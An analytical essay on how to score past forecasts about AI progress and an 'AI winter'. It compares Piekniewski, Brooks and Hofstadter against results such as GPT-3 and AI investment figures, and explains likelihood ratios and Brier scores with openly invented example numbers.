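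The reasoning has some basis, since every collapse in funding begins from a high point. But enthusiasm is also high in boom years that don't end in a collapse. If a boom lasts ten years, someone who predicts every year that it is the last will be wrong nine times. To do better, a forecaster has to identify something that would be different in the last year, such as startups failing to raise their first money. Piekniewski had suggested that sign in 2018, but his later reviews were mostly about individual companies that failed, which also happens in good years.

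Silence is harder for readers to notice than any of the other responses, because they have to know what is missing. It also did the most damage to Piekniewski's reviews, which left out GPT-3, the result that most directly contradicted his forecast. He was often right about what he did cover, such as Tesla's promises and the weak finances of certain startups, so a regular reader would have thought the forecast was doing well. If he had argued that GPT-3 was a toy, as Brooks did, readers could have judged the argument.

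Brooks has marked down at least one of his own forecasts that proved correct. He had predicted that no American freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and none did. In January 2022 he wrote that nobody was even working on such lanes, asked whether he deserved credit for predicting that they would take a while, and changed the forecast's green mark to another colour to show that he had been too optimistic. He also asked whether he could be unbiased after 45 years in the field and six companies, and answered "Probably not."

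In his January 2026 scorecard, as quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2026), Brooks found that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic. This is largely fair for cars, robots and space travel, but not for language models, about which he was too pessimistic. He underrated GPT-3 in 2021, and in 2022 he still thought that transformers were less important than people imagined. He came closest to acknowledging this in January 2025, when he asked whether he had seen language models coming and answered "No and yes."

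Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind more openly. In early 2018 he argued in *The Atlantic* that Google's translation program was shallow and processed text without understanding it. In June 2022 he described in *The Economist* how GPT-3 had confidently answered nonsensical questions, including one about the world record for walking across the English Channel. A year later, after GPT-4 came out, he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he now expected computers to overtake people before long, which frightened him. His new forecast may be wrong, but he said which belief he had given up, and neither Piekniewski nor Brooks did that for GPT-3 in these reviews.

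## How much the results count, and how specific the forecasts were

GPT-3 is strong evidence that deep learning research had not stalled by 2020, but weak evidence about whether investors would later lose patience. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by dividing the probability of an observation under one hypothesis by its probability under a rival hypothesis. A ratio of 1 means the observation favors neither hypothesis, and the further the ratio is from 1, the stronger the evidence.

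### A worked example

All the probabilities in this example are invented. In May 2018 someone thinks deep learning research is equally likely to have stalled or to be advancing as fast as ever. She also puts a 30 percent chance on a collapse in AI investment within a few years. Then a breakthrough as large as GPT-3 arrives before the end of 2020.

| | Research has stalled | Investment will collapse |
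|---|---|---|
| Probability before the breakthrough | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of a breakthrough if the claim is true | 10% | 45% |
| Chance of a breakthrough if the claim is false | 60% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.17 | 0.9 |
| Probability after the breakthrough | 14% | 28% |

She gets the last row by multiplying the odds by the ratio. The odds on a stall were 1 to 1 and become 1 to 6, a probability of one in seven. The odds on a collapse were 3 to 7 and become 2.7 to 7, so she has hardly any reason to revise that forecast. The 45 and 50 percent are so close because breakthroughs happen whether or not a boom ends badly.

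People who agree about how AI will develop can still disagree about the market for it. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Marcus (not Gary Marcus) and Remmelt both expect AI to develop more gradually than some popular forecasts. Remmelt expects a crash by 2029 because companies are spending so much on data centres to run products that are becoming interchangeable, while Marcus expects customers to keep paying.

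The 10 percent is the easiest number in the table to dispute. A sceptic could say that even a stalled field has occasional breakthroughs and put the chance of one at 30 percent. The breakthrough would then lower the probability of a stall only to 33 percent. François Chollet wrote in 2018 that progress was the slowest in five years, but he didn't say how many breakthroughs to expect from a slow field, so his critics can choose 10 percent and his defenders 30 percent.

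### Other results from 2018 to 2020

GPT-2, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 are famous because they succeeded, and picking three famous successes after the event can make almost any period look good. Here are some other results from the same years.

| Date | Result | Bearing on the claim that research had stalled |
|---|---|---|
| By June 2018 | Researchers collect new pictures for CIFAR-10, a standard image test, and the scores of existing programs drop substantially | Supports it a little, since some earlier progress was less solid than it looked |
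| October 2018 | Google publishes BERT, a transformer that sets records on eleven language tasks | Counts against it |
| October 2018 | Rethink Robotics closes | Very little, since this was mainly a business failure |
| Late 2018 | OpenAI and Uber solve the video game Montezuma's Revenge | Counts against it, though only in a game |
| January 2019 | DeepMind announces that its program AlphaStar has beaten two professional players at StarCraft II | Counts against it, though only in a game |
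| June 2019 | Apple takes over Drive.ai, a self-driving startup that was reportedly days from running out of cash | Very little |
| October 2019 | OpenAI's robot hand solves a Rubik's cube, in about 20 percent of attempts by Piekniewski's account | Mixed |

This list is less impressive than GPT-2, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, but it doesn't look like a stall. The clearest failures are companies, and most of the research results are advances. BERT deserves more attention in this argument than it usually gets, because it appeared less than five months after Piekniewski's post and was already a sign of how much transformers could do with language.

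Another example with invented numbers shows how much selection matters. Suppose a hundred prominent research projects were under way, each with a 1 percent chance of becoming famous if the field was stalled and a 3 percent chance if it was advancing.

| Famous successes | Chance in a stalled field | Chance in an advancing field | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 63% | 95% | 1.5 |
| At least two | 26% | 80% | 3 |
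| At least three | 8% | 58% | 7 |

So finding one success in a search of the period shows very little. Three successes are much better evidence if they are separate, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 aren't really separate, because OpenAI made GPT-3 largely by enlarging GPT-2. If those two count as one success, the ratio drops from 7 to about 3.

Piekniewski's reviews have the opposite bias, since he mostly collected failures. Choosing the tests before the results are in avoids both biases. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues did this for the debate about AI risk. They interviewed 21 specialists and three highly skilled general forecasters, and produced 75 forecasting questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views. They also had each question rated for how much people would learn from its answer about the distant outcome they cared about. If Piekniewski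 and his critics had done the same in 2018, they might have left out games altogether, and they might not have included a language model.

### How GPT-2 and GPT-3 looked at the time

GPT-2 looks more important now than it did in 2019, because we know what came next. *Another AI winter*, a long forum post from that year about AI booms and busts, mentions GPT-2 once. It doesn't discuss what the model could do, and takes OpenAI's reluctance to publish it as a weak hint that leading companies were becoming more secretive.

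Even people who were excited about GPT-3 underestimated its effects. In *Scaling hypothesis*, Gwern criticised AI researchers for having no coherent model of how progress happens and for learning nothing from failed predictions, but also thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach because of GPT-3, let alone start an "arms race". According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, private AI companies received 28 investments of more than $1 billion each in 2025.

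In September 2021, more than a year after the GPT-3 paper, *A.I. avoids a long, cold winter* (Vanian, 2021) still described progress in AI as slow compared with earlier expectations. Vanian credited transformers with better translation and more human-sounding text, but thought they would probably be used for tasks like helping call centre workers identify customers' problems.

A fair score for a forecast depends on how surprising GPT-2 was in February 2019, when it wrote poor summaries and scored 4 percent on Natural Questions. It was some evidence against a stall, but not much. Giving GPT-2 extra weight because it led to GPT-3, and then counting GPT-3 as well, uses the same evidence twice.

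### Forecasts made after GPT-2

Piekniewski described a related mistake in his June 2018 follow-up, when discussing the CIFAR-10 result. He pointed out that a test set gives an unbiased score only once. After that, researchers know how their programs scored and choose new designs based on those scores, so the scores drift upwards even if the programs are no better on new pictures.

A result can't properly test a forecast by somebody who had already seen that result. All three systems test what Brooks, Marcus and Piekniewski wrote in 2018. Only GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 test Pesenti's remark about the wall and the BBC's article, and only AlphaFold 2 clearly tests The Economist's report.

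A later forecast can be checked against fewer results, but a mistake in it is harder to excuse. By the end of 2019, anyone could read how GPT-2's results had improved with model size, evidence that a sceptic in May 2018 did not have.

### A winter "at some point"

Piekniewski's May 2018 forecast of a winter "at some point" set no deadline, so no result can refute it while a later winter remains possible. In May 2021 he wrote that he was still convinced the boom would end. That September, Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Vanian that the field had "dodged our first threat of an A.I. winter" in the previous five years. Both could be right, because Littman was referring only to those five years.

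Years without a winter can still count against an undated forecast, but how much depends on how soon the forecaster expected one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a winter in any year is 3 percent if Piekniewski was wrong about the state of the field. The table shows how much eight years without a winter count against his forecast, depending on how soon he expected one.

| Yearly chance of a winter if he was right | Chance of eight years without one | Likelihood ratio against 3% a year |
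|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 0.13 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.55 |
| 5% | 66% | 0.85 |

The eight years since 2018 count heavily against Piekniewski's forecast if he meant 25 percent a year, but only slightly if he meant 5 percent. He wrote "perhaps sooner rather than later", which suggests one of the higher rates, but five months later he thought it would "take a while" for the bubble to deflate. Readers can't tell which row applies, so the forecast is hard to score even with a long record.

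The May 2018 post also makes a claim that readers could test much sooner, that signs of a huge decline in deep learning were "already visible". If the signs were real, the following months should have been disappointing. Instead, BERT appeared in October, the first AlphaFold won CASP13 in December, and OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. These results show that the signs he relied on were poor, though not that a winter would never come.

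### Forecasts with dates

Some of Piekniewski's forecasts were precise. In 2019 Tesla promised a million self-driving cars by 2020, and it used that promise to raise money in May. In *AI update, late 2019*, Piekniewski forecast "exactly zero" fully autonomous Teslas in 2020 and "most likely" none through at least 2023. He expected nothing really usable by 2025.

This is a much better forecast than the one about an AI winter. It names a company, a number and several years, and the change from "exactly" to "most likely" shows where he was less sure. It also contradicts Tesla's statements at the time, so one of them had to be wrong. He was right through 2023. Even in July 2026, by Brooks's account, Tesla's driverless taxis all had a human driver on board or in a car following behind.

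Piekniewski's forecast about Waymo, Google's self-driving project, was nearly as specific. In June 2018 he noted that it had existed for ten years and expected it to last another ten, at a loss, unless one of its cars hit and killed somebody. Waymo is still operating more than eight years later.

Brooks attached dates to all his predictions, but most can fail only if the event happens too early. Of the 18 in his table on cars, only one, about cities that ban human drivers from some areas, includes a latest date. The other 17 would be right even if nothing new ever happened on the roads.

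A "no earlier than" date is nearly worthless as a forecast unless well-informed people expect the event sooner. Brooks now thinks his predictions about people on Mars were wildly optimistic, but because he wrote "no earlier than", he expects to mark them "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036. His predictions about cars still deserve credit, because in 2018 several large companies were promising earlier dates.

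Even when a forecast has a date, people can disagree about what its wording means. Shortly before publishing his predictions, Brooks tweeted that the last time people went to the Moon, they did it without AI or machine learning. Somebody replied that the spacecraft's tracking relied on Kalman filtering, a statistical method for estimating a position from noisy measurements, and that this was machine learning. Brooks answered that a Kalman filter doesn't learn in the usual sense because it saves nothing for later problems. He predicted that people would claim that events he had placed far in the future had already happened, and people later made that claim about Waymo.

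Forecasters who take on harder questions will be wrong more often, so comparing them only by how often they are right is misleading. The State of AI Report, an annual review from the investor Air Street, has graded 59 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 53 percent as correct. Brooks had 14 correct and one wrong by January 2023. But some of the report's predictions would have been false if nothing had changed. In 2020 it predicted that networks using attention, the technique behind GPT-3, would move from language to computer vision and achieve the best results there, which soon happened.

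Dated forecasts also show in which direction people were wrong, which a general claim such as "AI is slowing down" would not capture. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecasts of AI milestones with what happened. A program that could write Python code for standard algorithms was forecast for 2026 and arrived in 2021. A machine that folds laundry as well as the best humans was forecast for mid-2021, and the article lists it as not yet achieved.

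### Guesses about GPT-3 from March 2019

On 21 March 2019, five weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2, a member of an online forum wrote down some guesses about its successor. The same person graded them after the GPT-3 paper came out.

| Question | Guess in March 2019 | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will it appear? | 2020 | May 2020 | Right |
| Will OpenAI make it and publicise it? | Not publicly known until 2021, though others may build open versions first | OpenAI published it in 2020 | Wrong |
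| What will it train on? | 400 gigabytes of text, plus pictures | 570 gigabytes of filtered web text, no pictures | Right on text, wrong on pictures |
| What will it do? | Translate, draw pictures from text and describe pictures, at 70 percent of human performance | Text only | Wrong on pictures |
| How many parameters? | 100 billion to a trillion | 175 billion | Right |
| How much computation? | No idea | Several thousand petaflop/s-days | No guess |

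The guess about parameters is the impressive one. The forecaster expected a model between 67 and 667 times the size of GPT-2 within two years, and GPT-3 was 117 times the size. Someone without inside information who took the trend in model size seriously could predict GPT-3's scale and date roughly right, shortly before Piekniewski dismissed GPT-2 as an amusement.

The forecaster also got some things wrong. Another forum member pointed out that several of the guesses depended on OpenAI's next GPT handling both text and pictures. It would have been safer to predict results that OpenAI could reach in several ways, such as a model with more than 100 billion parameters or machine-written articles of human quality. OpenAI did make a program that drew pictures from text, the first DALL-E, but announced it separately in January 2021.

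The guesses have weaknesses as evidence. "70 percent of human performance" has no clear meaning unless a test is specified. None of the guesses came with a probability, so nobody can tell whether the forecaster was lucky or well calibrated. Selection bias is again a problem, because people are more likely to return to old guesses that turned out well. The forecaster also predicted GPT-3's size but not how much the larger size would improve it, which was what the dispute over scaling was about.

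### Piekniewski's forecast with a number and a date

A version of the 2018 forecast that anyone could score might read as follows:

*By the end of 2023, yearly corporate investment in AI worldwide will have fallen at least 50 percent below its highest earlier level, according to Stanford's AI Index. Probability: 70 percent.*

The 70 percent is a guess at what Piekniewski meant by "fairly positive", and he might have preferred a later date. But with this wording, scoring the forecast takes a few minutes. These are the totals from Stanford HAI.

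| Year | Investment ($ billion) | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 53.7 | |
| 2018 | 79.6 | +48% |
| 2019 | 103.3 | +30% |
| 2020 | 221.9 | +115% |
| 2021 | 360.7 | +63% |
| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% |
| 2023 | 201.0 | −21% |
| 2024 | 253.0 | +26% |
| 2025 | 581.7 | +130% |

Investment fell by 44 percent from 2021 to 2023, so the rewritten forecast is narrowly false. Few people remember those years as the start of an AI winter, partly because ChatGPT came out in the middle of them. Investment in 2023 was still two and a half times its 2018 level. An investor who read Piekniewski's post in 2018 might care more about that increase than about the fall from a peak that was still three years away.

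The choice of measure could have reversed the result. The totals combine private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings. Between 2021 and 2023, mergers and acquisitions fell by 53 percent but private investment by only 28 percent. The amounts also vary between sources. *AI Winter Sets In* gave $9.3 billion for 2018, about a ninth of Stanford's figure, because it covers only venture funding for startups. Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2025) notes that the Stanford data leave out publicly traded companies and firms' internal spending on research and infrastructure. The totals might therefore hardly change if Google or Microsoft halved its AI budget.

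A good forecasting question specifies in advance how it will be resolved. Good Judgment Open's *Will total global corporate investment in AI in 2023 reach or exceed* (2023) set a threshold of $300 billion and used the 2023 figure as first published in the 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index. Naming the edition prevents a dispute if Stanford later revises the number.

Public interest needs a separate question because it does not always follow funding. AI Futures' *AI Winter Is Coming?* found that growth in Google searches about AI had slowed considerably over a few years while funding kept growing exponentially. Investment can also fall by half without a winter in the usual sense. After the dot-com crash, investors lost a great deal of money on internet companies, but people used the internet more every year.

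Some people tried to put numbers on the talk of a winter. Three weeks after Piekniewski's post, Anthony (2018), in *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the index's value at the end of 2021. The community's forecast was −0.632 and the result was −0.5. An index like this is easy to score, but readers can't interpret its value without knowing the formula, whereas most people understand a 50 percent fall in investment.

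At a 2019 conference, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a simpler question: whether DeepMind's staff would shrink by 20 percent within a year. He explained in the comments on *Another AI winter* that he was proposing a topic for others to forecast, not making a prediction. He liked the question because people could check the answer within a year and it would bear on larger questions. One commenter thought DeepMind might cut its applied staff to concentrate on research, which would be little evidence of a winter. Another replied that a retreat from applications to research is just what happens in a winter. They agreed on how to measure the result but not on what it would mean, so they would also have needed to settle the likelihood ratio.

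Piekniewski had also said that the youngest startups would lose funding first. Stanford HAI's annual count of newly funded AI companies is a reasonable way to check this. There were 3,499 in 2025, 71 percent more than in 2024.

### Brier scores for two forecasters

If a forecast gives a probability, a Brier score can measure its error. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident but wrong forecast scores 1, and a 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 either way.

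Imagine that in 2018 a sceptic gave the rewritten forecast a 70 percent chance and an optimist gave it 10 percent. Investment did not fall by half, so the outcome is 0:

- Sceptic: (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49
- Optimist: (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01

The optimist did far better. But if the two forecasters had set the threshold at a 40 percent fall and given the same probabilities, the outcome would have been 1, and the sceptic would have scored 0.09 against the optimist's 0.81. In practice both would have thought a smaller fall more likely, but the example shows how little one question can prove. The sceptic gave a 30 percent chance to what happened and the optimist gave it 90 percent, so the likelihood ratio favours the optimist by a factor of only 3. Showing that one of them was the better forecaster would take several questions, with the scores averaged.

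Because the error is squared, forecasters expect the best score when they state the probability they actually believe. If the sceptic believes 70 percent and says 70 percent, his expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If he exaggerates and says 100 percent, his expected score rises to 0.30, which is worse. A columnist who writes that a winter is certain when she thinks it is only likely faces no such penalty.

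Probabilities don't help much without a clear outcome. *Another AI winter* looked about five years ahead and put a 10 percent chance on a clear decline in AI overall, 40 percent on clearly no decline and 50 percent on an ambiguous answer. Investment dropped by 44 percent and then recovered by 2024 to about two and a half times its 2019 level. This could count as ambiguous or as clearly no decline, and the forecast's score depends on which. The same post contains a much better forecast, an offer to bet that AI researchers would spend more on computation in 2024 than in 2019, and that bet would have won easily.

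Optimists can lose points in the same way. Metaculus' *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* asked whether anyone would train a system with about 6 × 10²³ operations before the end of 2018. The 141 forecasters gave it a 40 percent chance, and it didn't happen, so their Brier score was 0.16. Even GPT-3, two years later, used about half that many operations.
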